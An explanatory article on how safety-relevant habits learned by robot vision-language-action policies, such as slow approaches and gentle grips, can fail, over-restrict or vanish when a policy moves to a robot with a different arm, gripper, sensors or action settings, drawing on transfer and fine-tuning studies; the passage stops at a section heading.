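# Why safety behavior learned on one robot body can fail on another

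## Robot policies, robot bodies and learned caution

A robot policy is a function that turns what a robot observes into the action it takes next. Researchers used to train a separate policy for each robot and task. Since 2023 they have increasingly trained policies that run on many robots, and these carry learned behaviors from one robot to another, including cautious ones such as approaching a person slowly or gripping a glass lightly. These behaviors are safe partly because of the arm, gripper and sensors used in training. On a different robot they can become dangerous, needlessly restrictive or meaningless, even if the policy retains everything it learned.

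Most of these policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA begins as a vision-language model, a neural network that has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures. Further training on robot data teaches it to output robot actions too. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, gave the class its name. By October 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) had reviewed 89 works in and around the field.

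### From demonstrations to a policy

The robot data are mostly recordings of people operating robots. In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance, using a second robot arm or a virtual-reality controller, while a computer logs camera images, joint positions and commands. Each recording is called a demonstration. Physical Intelligence trained its VLA π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Open X-Embodiment, which combines data from 21 institutions, holds more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot.

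A policy trained on demonstrations learns to imitate the operator. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective, which is to adjust the policy π to maximize the average of log π(a* | h, c). Here a* stands for the actions the operator took, h for the history of observations and actions up to that point, and c for the context, such as a text instruction. The policy scores well when it gives high probability to what the operator did. The score has no term for force, speed or injury, so the policy learns an operator's care and any slowness caused by lagging equipment without distinguishing between them.

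Fine-tuning is further training of an existing policy on data from the robot or task where it will work. Kadam and Parsa call it the default way to adapt a VLA to its target robot. Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) write in *LAP* that existing VLAs stay tightly coupled to the robots in their training data and typically need costly fine-tuning for a new one. Fine-tuning has been getting easier. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that its Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 model adapts to new two-armed robots in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even when their shapes and sensors differ drastically. A set that small can teach a task, but it probably includes few situations that call for caution, such as a child reaching across the table or a cracked glass. In those situations, the policy has to rely on what it learned from other robots.

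### What goes in and what comes out

At each step, a typical VLA receives images from one or more cameras, a text instruction, and the robot's own state, meaning its joint angles and gripper opening. Kadam and Parsa write the policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), where the observation oₜ contains these inputs and Aₜ is a chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the model predicts in one pass. The standard input doesn't include touch or force readings unless a designer adds them. Most VLAs also receive only the current observation, so they have no record of whether the object in the gripper slipped a second ago.

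An action is usually either a small step of the robot's hand (for example, two centimeters forward and a few degrees of rotation) or a target angle for each joint, along with a gripper command. Software converts the model's output into physical units by reversing the action normalization that put the training data on a standard range. The robot's own controller then drives the motors.

### The robot body

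The robot body, which the research literature calls the embodiment, is the physical machine that a policy controls: its links, joints, motors, gripper, payload and sensors. Kinematics is the geometry that determines where each part of the arm is for a given set of joint angles. Two arms with different link lengths can have their grippers at the same point but their elbows in different places.

The end effector is the gripper, hand or tool at the end of the arm. Grippers that look alike on camera can work differently. A force-controlled gripper squeezes no harder than the force it is commanded to apply. A position-controlled gripper closes toward a commanded width and keeps pressing on any object in the way. Payload is the mass the arm carries beyond its own links, including the tool and whatever it holds. Sensors include cameras and the encoders that measure joint angles. Some robots also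 have force or touch sensors at the wrist or fingertips, but many do not.

### How caution enters without a rule

Learned caution is a safety-relevant habit stored in a policy's weights, such as slowing near people or closing a gripper gently. It can develop without any engineer programming or intending it.

The clearest example is speed, which policies copy from their demonstrations. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) attributes the pace of demonstrations to the equipment and the operator as well as the task. Teleoperating a robot is slower than moving a handheld gripper directly, and novices hesitate where experienced operators do not. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) also cites the mismatch between human and robot bodies and the delay in the equipment. Moon and colleagues retimed demonstrations to a faster human pace, fine-tuned a policy on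 them and added a controller that kept the robot within its limits. A real arm then stacked cups in 3.50 seconds instead of 6.02 and succeeded in 29 of 30 trials, as often as with the slower policy.

About two fifths of the original time was therefore unnecessary for stacking cups. The extra time may still have been useful, since a slow arm gives a bystander time to move away, but a cup-stacking score doesn't measure that benefit. Much of the apparent caution in a robot's movements may have started as lag and hesitation.

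A robot policy can learn a gentle grip more directly, from the operators who demonstrate the task. In *RUMI* (Avdiu, Bien and colleagues, 2026), operators packed a fragile light bulb and a heavy transformer block in simulation, and any grip above 10 newtons on the bulb counted as a break. In one condition, the operator's handheld device locked when the simulated gripper touched something, and any further squeeze became a force command. Operators then held the bulb with 5.66 newtons on average, and the policy trained on their demonstrations used 5.42. With the lock off, operators set the gripper's width by eye, and their average grip on the bulb rose to 18.46 newtons. A policy trained the same way on these demonstrations broke the bulb in all 100 attempts.

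Both the feedback to the operator and the way of commanding the gripper changed between those conditions, so the result does not show which mattered more. It does show that the gentle grip came from a person, a device and a gripper working together, and that the policy learned only the resulting grip. The task did not always need more force. Without feedback, operators held the block less firmly (15.83 newtons against 22.82), and the policy still succeeded 99% of the time. The policy was a small imitation model, not a VLA. It ran on the same simulated gripper it had learned on, so the experiment is evidence of how a policy acquires caution but does not show whether that caution would carry over to another robot.

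*PACE* (2026) isolates the effect of force feedback on operators by comparing 162 demonstrations of a pin-insertion task with feedback and 162 without, keeping everything else the same. Peak contact force averaged 10.0 newtons when operators could feel the contact and 16.7 when they could not. The forces also varied much more without feedback.

It is harder to know what triggers a gentle habit once the policy has learned it. *FACTR* (2025) points out that a policy that receives force readings can overfit to the camera images and disregard the force input. So a policy that holds bulbs softly might be responding to fingertip pressure, to the look of a bulb, or to the gripper opening at which operators usually stopped. These cues occur together on the original robot, so it makes no practical difference there which one the policy uses. It matters a great deal on a robot with no touch sensor,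 because the pressure cue is missing.

### Three things called safety behavior

The literature uses "safety" for several properties. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes physical, procedural, operational and semantic safety. When the robot body changes, it is more useful to sort safety behavior by how much it depends on the body.

Some safety behavior depends on judging what an action means, such as knowing not to hand someone a knife blade first or put a phone on a cooktop. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests such judgments with paired scenes that call for the same motion but differ in meaning, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. After fine-tuning on safe tasks only, four VLAs completed more of the safe tasks and also more of their hazardous counterparts. The same pattern appeared on a physical arm. The training had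 improved the motor skills used in both kinds of task without teaching the policies when to refuse, so this kind of failure can occur even when the robot stays the same.

Other safety behavior is a pattern of motion, such as slowing down near a person or taking a longer path around a hand. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of behavior separately from judgment. Four of its five groups of simulated tasks concern physical execution, including steering around a human hand that holds an object, and the fifth concerns instructions that the robot should refuse.

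The third sense is a physical margin, such as keeping contact below a force limit or stopping the arm short. This margin is the gap between what the robot does and the point at which harm begins, and engineers measure it in speed, force, distance or time. A policy can learn and repeat a pattern of motion, but it cannot store a margin in the same way, because the margin depends on the policy, the body and the surroundings together. Google DeepMind (2025) assigns collision avoidance and limits on contact force to low-level controllers "specific to each particular embodiment". *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a similar division, with reasoning about meaning at the top and separate physical safety subsystems underneath.

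Judgments about meaning should transfer between robots most easily, and margins least easily. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in their survey, *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*. Robots can often share plans and task meaning, but the same command to move the hand slightly forward can produce different pressure on another machine. Three of the researchers sorted 21 groups of methods by the main work each leaves to do on a new robot, and placed none under safety and recovery. Rather than treating the problem as solved, Domae and colleagues conclude that stopping safely and recovering after a failure has not yet become a central research target for these models.

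### An invented example and four outcomes

In an invented example, a company trains a policy to clear tables using a light arm with a force-sensing gripper. Operators record demonstrations while people sit at the table. They slow the arm whenever a hand comes near, and they close the gripper only until the fingertips register contact. When someone tugs at a glass to take it back, the force reading jumps and the operators let go. They lift a full jug slowly because it is close to the most the arm can carry, and they pass knives handle first. The policy learns all of this, with the gripper's force readings among its inputs. The company then buys a heavier arm with a position-controlled gripper and no touch sensing, records 150 demonstrations on it, mostly in an empty room, and fine-tunes the policy. The example assumes that the policy forgets nothing it learned on the first arm.

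Some of the safety behaviors a policy learned on one robot body still protect people when it runs on another. For example, the robot still hands over a knife handle first, because the right way to present a knife does not depend on the arm's mass. However, the new gripper must be able to hold the blade without dropping it.

Other habits restrict the robot needlessly. The robot still lifts the jug slowly, although the new arm could lift it with ease. This harms nobody, but it tempts the company to speed up the whole policy, including when the arm moves near people.

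A habit learned on one robot can also be dangerous on another. The new arm slows to the same speed near a hand as the old one did, but its effective mass (the mass a person would feel at the point of contact) is larger, so the safety margin is smaller. The gripper may be more dangerous than the arm. The old gripper stopped closing when its fingertips registered contact. The new one receives a target width slightly smaller than the glass and presses on the glass with an unspecified force as it tries to reach that width.

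A habit can also remain in the policy's weights but have no effect because the new robot lacks the signal that triggers it. The policy learned to let go when the force reading jumped. The new robot doesn't supply that reading, so the gripper holds on when a person tugs at the glass.

The same learned behavior can have different outcomes on different robots. Slowing near people may still protect them if the new arm is slightly heavier than the one used in training, but not if it is much heavier. Behind a safety fence, slowing only wastes time. Inspecting the policy's parameters cannot show which outcome to expect, because the outcome also depends on the robot's body.

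Fine-tuning on the 150 new demonstrations could also teach the policy a harder grip, even if it kept all its older habits. Operators who work the heavy arm without touch feedback are in much the same position as those in *RUMI* who set the grip by eye and squeezed the bulb more than three times as hard.

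## What carries over when a policy moves to a new robot

Since Open X-Embodiment appeared in 2023, training on data from many robots has had mixed results. According to *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (Sridhar, Gao and colleagues, 2026), data from other robots has sometimes helped a policy handle new conditions or learn new skills, but the resulting policies often do little better than ones trained only on the target robot's data. Sridhar and colleagues attribute this to large differences between robots in camera images and action formats.

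By 2026 researchers were testing a harder case, zero-shot transfer, in which a policy runs on a robot that supplied none of its training data. These tests are useful for studying safety because the policy's weights do not change, so forgetting cannot be the cause if its behavior gets worse on the new robot.

### Running a policy on a robot it has never controlled

In their model, LAP-3B, Zha and colleagues changed what a VLA learns to predict. Software converts each recorded hand movement into a short phrase, such as "move forward 5 cm", and the vision-language model learns to produce these phrases. A smaller network uses the larger model's internal features to output the continuous motion. The phrases resemble the text the vision-language model originally learned from, and they describe the same hand movement on any arm.

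The test used three robots that were not in the training data: a Franka arm with an unfamiliar gripper and wrist camera, a YAM arm, and a Kinova arm. Each robot attempted two tasks, 20 times each, with no fine-tuning. LAP-3B averaged more than 50% success, about twice the rate of the strongest comparison model. Every publicly released VLA in the test scored zero, including a version of π0.5 (the successor to π0) that worked well on the Franka setup it was built for.

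A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Missing the cup therefore counted the same as driving the gripper into the table. A trial could also include a hard collision and still count as a success.

In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead gave the policy a description of the robot's body. The description includes each joint's type, current angle, connections to other joints, and position and axis of motion relative to the camera. For training, planning software generated about 1.03 million successful trajectories in simulation, using some 800,000 different arms. In 2,000 test episodes where both the arm and the scene were new to the policy, OmniAct succeeded 63.0% of the time without fine-tuning, compared with 17.8% for π0.5.

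The gap between those two figures overstates what the body description contributes. The π0.5 version in the comparison specializes in one Franka setup, so it had no training on such varied arms. Fan and colleagues also trained a policy on the same simulated trajectories without the joint description, which is a fairer comparison. It reached 57.9%, so the description added about five points.

The joint description mattered more on a physical arm that differed from most of the training set. On an OpenYAM arm, with a gripper new to every policy, OmniAct completed 13 of 20 pick-and-place trials, while the policy without the joint description completed none. On a Franka, they had completed 14 and 11, respectively. LAP-3B also completed none on the OpenYAM, but Fan and colleagues reported a 30% success rate for it on a related YAM arm. Even a modest change of hardware can therefore greatly affect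 performance.

Their results group unsafe behavior with failure. For the OpenYAM, three models (including π0.5) have a label meaning that the model failed or behaved "completely unsafely" on every attempt, so a reader can't tell which happened.

OmniAct adapts its movements to the body. At the edge of a short arm's reach, it approached an object from the side, whereas with a longer arm it came down from above. But the body description covers only geometry, not mass or motor strength, and the Franka in these tests has about five times the mass of the OpenYAM (18.3 kg against 3.6 kg). The training tasks were picking, placing, opening and closing, so the policy also couldn't learn from them to slow down near people.

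*VLMs are Native Action Models* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest drop in performance between two robots. Its method draws the gripper's coordinate axes onto the wrist-camera image and supplies the measured distance to the nearest surface ahead. A vision-language model then writes each movement as a line of numbers relative to those axes, and conventional software calculates the joint angles for whichever arm is in use.

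Researchers fine-tuned a model on teleoperated recordings from a six-joint UR3 arm, then ran it on a seven-joint Flexiv arm with no Flexiv data. Across six tasks, such as folding a T-shirt and hanging a cup on a peg, average success was 63.9% on the UR3 and 62.2% on the Flexiv. At 30 trials per task, the number used in their zero-shot tests, the largest difference on any task would be one trial.

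That transfer relied heavily on the camera calibration, the depth sensor and each arm's own kinematics software, which are all outside the learned model. In a separate test without fine-tuning, success fell from 79.4% to zero when Yi and colleagues removed either the drawn axes or the distance reading. The model's contribution to the transfer was choosing where the hand should go next. The success rates do not measure where the extra joint put the elbow, how fast the arm moved or how hard it pressed.

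Companies have started to sell zero-shot control. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) introduced a paid service for two-armed robots with parallel grippers. Its evidence includes clips from physical robots and up to five hand-picked runs on each of 27 simulated ones. Selected clips can show that a behavior is possible, but not how often the robot fails or what it does when that happens.

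### Adding a little data from the new robot

Zha and colleagues still had to fine-tune LAP-3B for harder tasks. With 20 demonstrations on the YAM arm, it got about halfway through a task that involved hanging a roll of tape on a rack. The comparison models needed roughly 2.5 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

Sridhar and colleagues studied fine-tuning under more controlled conditions, in simulation. They trained policies on data from three source arms, then fine-tuned them on a mix of that data and 50 demonstrations per task from a target robot. Some policies also learned to predict a "behavior-aligned representation", a description of the task that should look much the same on any robot. The most useful one was the gripper's predicted path across the camera image. On most tasks, these representations helped more when there was more data from other robots.

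Their target robots included one Panda arm with two different grippers, which isolates the effect of the gripper. The policy often matched or beat one pre-trained on the target robot itself when the gripper also appeared in the source data. It fell well short of that standard with the Panda's original gripper, which the source data lacked. The arm, controller and action format were the same, so the cause must lie in how the gripper looks on camera or how it makes contact. This is a concern for learned caution because the gripper is the part that touches the glass.

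Results on physical hardware are less encouraging. In a master's thesis from the University of Tartu, *Adaptation and Generalisation of a Vision-Language-Action Model on a New Embodiment*, Skrodelis (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 to pick and place objects with a UR5e arm. The model did not work without fine-tuning, even though the training data for its predecessor, π0, included the same type of arm. Skrodelis trained 87 checkpoints on datasets of up to 50 demonstrations and got the best results from as few as 10. The chosen policy made 80% task progress in the conditions it had trained on. Across 17 altered conditions, it averaged 40% and did not complete the task in any trial.

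The policy completed no trial with a different gripper either. The thesis reports that it generalized to that gripper, which seems to contradict the simulated result, but the finding concerns partial progress and gives little reason to think that a gripper can be swapped safely.

*Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) argues that the label "unseen" is a poor guide to how hard it is to transfer a policy to a robot. The studies support this. π0.5 failed on a familiar kind of arm in an unfamiliar setup, while OmniAct worked on an arm unlike almost anything in its training data.

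| Study | Training on the target robot | Main result | What the score covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zha and colleagues | None in the zero-shot tests | Over 50% on three physical robots | Completed tasks |
| Fan and colleagues | None | 63.0% on new simulated arms, 13 of 20 on a physical OpenYAM | Completed tasks, with unsafe behavior merged into failure |
| Yi and colleagues | None, after fine-tuning on the UR3 | 63.9% on the UR3, 62.2% on the Flexiv | Completed tasks |
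| Sridhar and colleagues | 50 demonstrations per task, mixed with older data | Strong transfer with a familiar gripper, weaker with a new one | Completed tasks in simulation |
| Skrodelis | Up to 50 demonstrations | 80% progress in training conditions, 40% in altered ones | Task progress and completion |

None of these headline results counts collisions or reports contact force or arm speed.

### Do similar bodies transfer better?

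*Neither Morphological Similarity nor Data Diversity Governs Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies* (2026), a preprint from July, disputes that a company reusing a careful policy would benefit from choosing one trained on a robot like its own. It covers 29 simulated robots, including 14 arms and 15 that walk on two or four legs. For each ordered pair of robots, the researchers froze the core of a small policy trained on the first robot, then trained new input and output layers on 30 demonstrations from the second.

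The preprint defines the transfer gain as

TG = success(transfer) − success(scratch)

where "scratch" is the same network trained on the same 30 demonstrations with no help from another robot. If similar bodies transfer better, the gain should shrink as the distance between bodies grows. The preprint calculates that distance from 13 features, including the number of joints, the total mass and the size of the workspace.

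Over 812 pairs, the average gain was 0.8 percentage points and the median was zero. The correlation between distance and gain was about 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A separate model used all 13 features to predict how much each robot would gain from training on the other 28. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.762 with the actual gains, lower than the 0.834 obtained by using only whether the robot was an arm. Many published claims about similarity would benefit from a comparison with a rule this simple.

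The preprint's broad conclusion is harder to accept. Average success was 35.4% with a transferred core and 34.6% without one. Almost no transfer took place, so there was nothing for similarity between robots to predict. The preprint also reports that the differences in results between source robots were smaller than the measurement noise.

The preprint includes a check that its method can detect transfer. On three arms with only five demonstrations, a core trained on the same arm improved success by 12.1 points, compared with 5.4 for a core trained on a different arm. So an identical body helped, although according to the preprint, part of the advantage may come from training on the identical task. The check does not show how well a core transfers between bodies that are neither identical nor very different.

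A frozen core from a single robot is also very different from a VLA trained on dozens of them. In tests by Fan and colleagues, the OpenYAM differed much more from the training arms than the Franka did. The policy without a joint description succeeded 11 times in 20 on the Franka and never on the OpenYAM, while OmniAct succeeded 14 times on the Franka and 13 on the OpenYAM. Two arms are too few to prove much, but the results suggest that a robot's difference from the training arms can greatly affect performance, and that the effect is smaller when the policy receives a description of the body.

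Robots can also be similar in appearance. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied world models in *XEWorld*. These models predict video of the results of a robot's actions. They rendered five two-armed robots in otherwise identical scenes and left out one robot at a time during training. The error in the predicted images rose with the visual difference between the left-out robot and the others (a correlation of 0.81). The correlation with differences in reachable workspace was weaker and less stable (0.55).

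Five robots are too few to put much weight on either number, and a world model is not a policy. Still, a policy with the same bias would treat two arms that look alike as similar, even if their masses differed. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) points to another kind of similarity, between tasks. When its policy learned new tasks on two simulated arms, which earlier modules it reused depended more on the task than on the robot.

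The preprint also claims that training on more kinds of robots helps only because it adds data. When the total amount of data stayed fixed, going from one source robot to six lowered success by 2.6 points, which is within the noise. This is a fair challenge to OmniAct, whose success fell by 26.8 points when Fan and colleagues cut the number of training arms to an eighth. Each arm supplied little more than one trajectory on average, so the cut removed most of the data as well as most of the variety.

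All the policy experiments on both sides of the dispute measure task success, and none measures harm, which matters most for safety. Similarity between robots could have no effect on success and still determine how much harm a robot does. Even if the preprint is right about success, it gives no reason to assume that caution learned on one arm will protect people around a very different one.

### Meaning and motion

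The idea that judgments about meaning transfer more easily than physical margins still rests on argument, because we lack direct measurements of safety judgments before and after a change of robot. The closest evidence comes from two experiments on ordinary tasks.

In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 on their own two-armed ALOHA robot without fine-tuning the model. Asked to pick up a red or green cube, it reached for the correct one in 80% of trials but never grasped it. The model's ability to match the instruction to the right object carried over to the new robot, but its precise motion did not. They suspect the cause was small differences in the grippers and the position of the overhead camera.

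*RESET* (2026) found a similar split in a system that writes robot programs and improves them through practice in simulation. The original robot's finished programs failed at every task on one new robot. On another, the Unitree G1 humanoid, they succeeded at one task, in 18% of layouts. After practice, the two robots averaged 80% and 77% success. The simulated world and the test for success carried over from the first robot, but the movement instructions did not. However, the test for success was a fixed part of the system, so this result does not show whether a judgment stored in a policy's weights would carry over.

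Both experiments support the argument, but they concern which object to pick up and when a task is finished, which are quite different from knowing when to refuse.

Fine-tuning can damage the part of a policy that transferred. Garg and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 30 demonstrations of picking up a green cube, which improved its grasp but weakened its response to the instruction. With objects that weren't in the demonstrations, its success rate rose from zero to 25%, but the share of trials in which it went for the correct object fell from 70% to 40%.

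A team that tracks only task success may miss this kind of damage. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) measured throughout fine-tuning how well a model's internal features lined up with the intended meaning of its actions. This alignment dropped early and only partly recovered. Success on familiar tasks rose almost throughout, while success on altered tasks rose and then fell, closely following the alignment measure.

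*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports the most dramatic drop. After a vision-language model was trained on robot data alone, its score on POPE, a test of whether it can tell which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score far higher. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers, so the score alone doesn't show how much visual knowledge it retained.

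### What fine-tuning can do to caution

New demonstrations may overwrite the old habit simply by leaving it out. When Garg and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 only on picking up cubes, the policy stopped moving objects toward a container, which it had attempted in 25% of trials before. In simulation, they fine-tuned a policy on two new stacking tasks, and its average on the ten original tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, with six falling to zero.

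By the same logic, training a policy on demonstrations in an empty room could erase its habit of slowing near people, even though no operator demonstrated rushing at anyone. This is an inference, since the experiment tracked whole tasks and did not measure caution within a task.

Plain fine-tuning also caused heavy forgetting in other studies. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found severe forgetting on recordings from physical robots. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained π0 on a series of simulated tasks, all on the same robot. In one set of tasks, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of about 70 percentage points as the model learned new ones.

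The "resistance" in that title appears when training on each new task also includes stored examples from earlier ones, a technique called experience replay. With about a fifth of the old data, the average drop in performance on the same set of tasks was close to zero. With 2%, the drops across the benchmarks were around 10 to 20 points. In the experiment, a few steps of further training could also restore skills that seemed lost, so a habit that has disappeared from a robot's behavior may still be present in some form in the weights.

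Replay may protect caution less well than it protects whole tasks. A random 2% of the old data will include plenty of ordinary reaching and grasping, but perhaps no example of a person tugging at a glass. Companies that buy a pre-trained model also usually don't have its training data, so they can't replay it.

Garg and colleagues worked around the missing data by running the original policy on the new robot and adding recordings of its behavior to the fine-tuning set. Average success on the ten old simulated tasks was 70.6%, compared with 16.6% without them. On the physical robot, they first removed recordings with unsafe contact, such as a gripper wedged against the rim of a laundry basket. Selecting and filtering the recordings required manual work. Without such filtering, the method could preserve dangerous habits along with careful ones.

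Fine-tuning may also leave the cautious behavior in place but tied to the old robot's appearance or sensor readings. Skrodelis describes a driving policy that learned to brake in response to an indicator light instead of pedestrians. Such a policy would brake properly in the original car and fail in one without the light. A robot policy could likewise slow down in response to how a hand looks from one camera position.

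Camera position alone can greatly affect a policy's performance. When Garg and colleagues pointed the simulated robot's head camera straight down and left everything else the same, including the policy's weights, average success on the ten tasks fell from 90.8% to 51.6%. Fine-tuning can teach a policy to do the new task from the new viewpoint, but if no person appears in the new demonstrations, the policy has no examples of what a nearby hand looks like from there.

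Third, the habit may survive fine-tuning and produce the same commands, but those commands no longer suit the body. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* gives the example of shaking out a garment, which may work well on one robot but require faster motion than another can manage. Slow, step-by-step unfolding suits the second robot better. The same problem applies to caution. In the previous section's invented example, the heavy arm slowed near a hand only as much as the light one had, which left a smaller safety margin. A test for forgetting would miss this problem because the policy still has the habit.

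### Telling forgetting from a mismatch of bodies

These three failures can look identical on the new robot. In the invented example, the company sees only that the heavy arm squeezes a glass too hard. It could learn more by putting the fine-tuned policy back on the light arm and testing it with the same glass.

The comparison can be written down simply. Let C(π, r) be a measure of caution when policy π runs on robot r, such as the share of trials in which the grip on a glass stays below a set force. Call the old robot A, the new robot B, the original policy π₁ and the fine-tuned policy π₂. Then

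forgetting = C(π₁, A) − C(π₂, A)

mismatch before fine-tuning = C(π₁, A) − C(π₁, B)

The first line compares two policies on the same robot, and the second compares one policy across two robots. A company that tests only the finished product measures C(π₂, B), which combines the effects of the new body and the new training.

Simulated results from Garg and colleagues show how the two quantities can differ, although the study measured task success rather than caution and moved a camera rather than changing the arm. Without fine-tuning, moving the camera lowered success by 39.2 points. In a separate run with the camera in its original place, fine-tuning on the stacking tasks lowered success on the old tasks by 74.2 points. They also fine-tuned the policy with the moved camera, and it then scored 21.4% on the old tasks. Because they did not return the camera to its old position and test that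 policy again, the effects of the new view and of forgetting can't be separated for it.

A test of caution should record the policy's commands as well as the physical result. A policy might behave carefully on the old robot because it has linked its careful habits to that robot's appearance. Good behavior on the old robot would then show that the habits survived, but not why they failed on the new one.

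| Fine-tuned policy on the old robot | Its commands on the new robot | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | Careless | Fine-tuning overwrote or suppressed the habit |
| Careful | Careless | The habit survives, but the new robot does not trigger it |
| Careful | The same careful commands, with unsafe force or distance | The habit survives but does not suit the new body |

The test only works if the old robot gets its own cameras, sensor inputs, unnormalization settings and controller back. Otherwise the policy may fail because of a wrong connection, and the result will look like forgetting. Restoring the old setup can be difficult. If the new robot has no force sensor, for example, engineers may have removed the force input from the policy before fine-tuning, and restoring that input means changing the policy under test.

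If the policy is careless on the old robot, briefly retraining it there can help show whether its safe habit was suppressed or erased. Fast recovery would suggest suppression, as in the experiments on lost skills. The policy would then be easier to repair, but until it is repaired, the robot is just as dangerous to anyone next to it.

A full experiment would train a cautious habit into a policy on robot A, fine-tune the policy for robot B, and measure the habit on both. No one appears to have published one. The UR3 and Flexiv results compare one policy on two arms, without fine-tuning it for the second arm or measuring caution. Chen and colleagues came closest to retesting on the old robot when they adapted their world model to a Franka with 25 recorded episodes. The error in its predicted images of the Franka fell by 30%, while the error for the UR5, one of the original training robots,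 rose by 69%. This is clear evidence of forgetting after a change of robot, but it concerns the quality of predicted video, not a policy's actions.

The light-bulb task in *RUMI* could be a starting point for the missing experiment. It already has a policy that grips gently and a set force at which the bulb counts as broken. Researchers could fine-tune that policy for a different gripper, using only demonstrations with heavy objects, and then measure how hard it grips the bulb with each gripper.

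## How the same model output becomes a different motion

The raw output of a VLA is a list of numbers without units, which software converts into distances or angles and sends to the arm at a certain rate. The conversion settings are usually stored outside the neural network, in a separate file or a line of configuration. Two robots can therefore run the same weights, produce the same output and move at very different speeds or in opposite directions.

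### From a number to a step

Robots record their actions in different units and over different ranges, so engineers normalize them before training. *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) identifies three common methods. The humanoid robot model GR00T N1 uses the minimum and maximum of the data, π0 uses the mean and standard deviation, and OpenVLA uses percentiles.

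For each dimension of movement, such as forward or up, the percentile method finds the values that 1% (q01) and 99% (q99) of the recorded actions fall below. *VLA Foundry* (Mercat, Keh and colleagues, 2026) explains that leaving out the extremes stops a few outliers from squeezing the rest of the data into a narrow band.

Researchers use two versions of the formula. Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, put the normalized value z on a scale from −1 to 1. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, they calculate the physical action a as

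a = q01 + (z + 1)/2 × (q99 − q01)

Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, uses a scale from 0 to 1:

a = q01 + z × (q99 − q01)

Either scale works as long as training and deployment use the same one. On the first scale, 0 is the middle of the range, and on the second it is the bottom. If the range runs from −1 cm to 1 cm, a 0 meant to keep the hand still would move it back 1 cm when read on the second scale.

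In an invented example on the −1 to 1 scale, a policy outputs 0.5 for forward motion. If the range is ±1 cm per step, the hand moves 0.5 cm each step. If the range is ±3 cm, the same output moves it 1.5 cm. At 10 steps a second, the hand's speed is 5 cm/s with the smaller range and 15 cm/s with the larger one. At 20 steps a second, those speeds double to 10 and 30 cm/s.

Some models can't output anything beyond the ends of the scale. *OpenVLA* (2024) divides the range between the two percentiles into 256 bins and predicts one of them. *Dynin-Robotics* (2026) clips recorded actions to the range before binning them. The statistics therefore set a speed limit along each axis for these models, whether or not anyone intended one. In the example, the limit is 10 cm/s with the narrow range at 10 steps a second, and 60 cm/s with the wide range at 20 steps a second. Clipping also reduces the fastest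 movements in the training data to the limit, which could include an operator snatching the arm away from a child.

### What the number measures

Even in physical units, a number is ambiguous. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), which introduced the combined dataset, kept each robot's original control scheme, so a value could stand for an absolute position, a relative one or a velocity. The paper warns that the same action vector "may induce very different motions for different robots". *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports that similar numbers can even stand for opposite directions. It converts each dataset's units, coordinates and directions before normalizing, because rescaling alone doesn't reconcile them.

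Relative positions also depend on what they are measured from. Mercat and colleagues measure every action in a predicted sequence from where the hand was when the prediction was made. Actions of 1, 2 and 3 cm therefore leave the hand 3 cm from its starting point. Software that treats the same numbers as successive steps moves it 6 cm.

### Control rate and action chunks

A robot's control rate is the number of actions it carries out each second. Hugging Face's *Normalization statistics*, a copy of Physical Intelligence's documentation for π0, lists 20 actions a second for UR5e and Franka arms and 50 for ARX and ALOHA arms. Both the rate and the meaning of an action can differ even for the same model of arm. A Franka in DROID, a widely used standard setup, runs at 15 actions a second, and its actions specify joint velocities instead of joint angles.

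When actions are positions or steps, a higher rate makes the robot faster in proportion. When they are velocities, it only shortens the time that each velocity lasts. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* that a policy that learns from thinned-out recordings but runs at the original rate can exceed the limits of the motors and compromise safety. For example, a policy that learned from every fourth position in a recording made at 60 positions per second would command four times the demonstrated speed if it ran at 60 positions per second.

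Most current policies also predict actions in chunks. The robot carries out all or part of each chunk before a new prediction takes over, and it doesn't respond to new camera images in the meantime. If the robot in the invented example carries out eight steps from each chunk, its hand travels 4 cm without new visual information when the range is ±1 cm, and 12 cm when it is ±3 cm. Lowering the control rate doesn't shorten this distance. It gives a person more time to move away, but it also delays the robot's response to them.

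Successive chunks rarely line up perfectly. In *Flash ALOHA* (2026), doubling the control rate made the average jump in commanded joint positions between chunks about 3 to 3.5 times as large. Skipping every other action, which also speeds up the robot, made it 1.5 to 2 times as large. *FreeSpeed* (2026) presents skipping actions and enlarging steps as ways to speed up a policy without retraining it. It evaluates them by task success and pace, so a setting could pass even if it removed most of the slowness a policy had learned around people.

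### From command to motor

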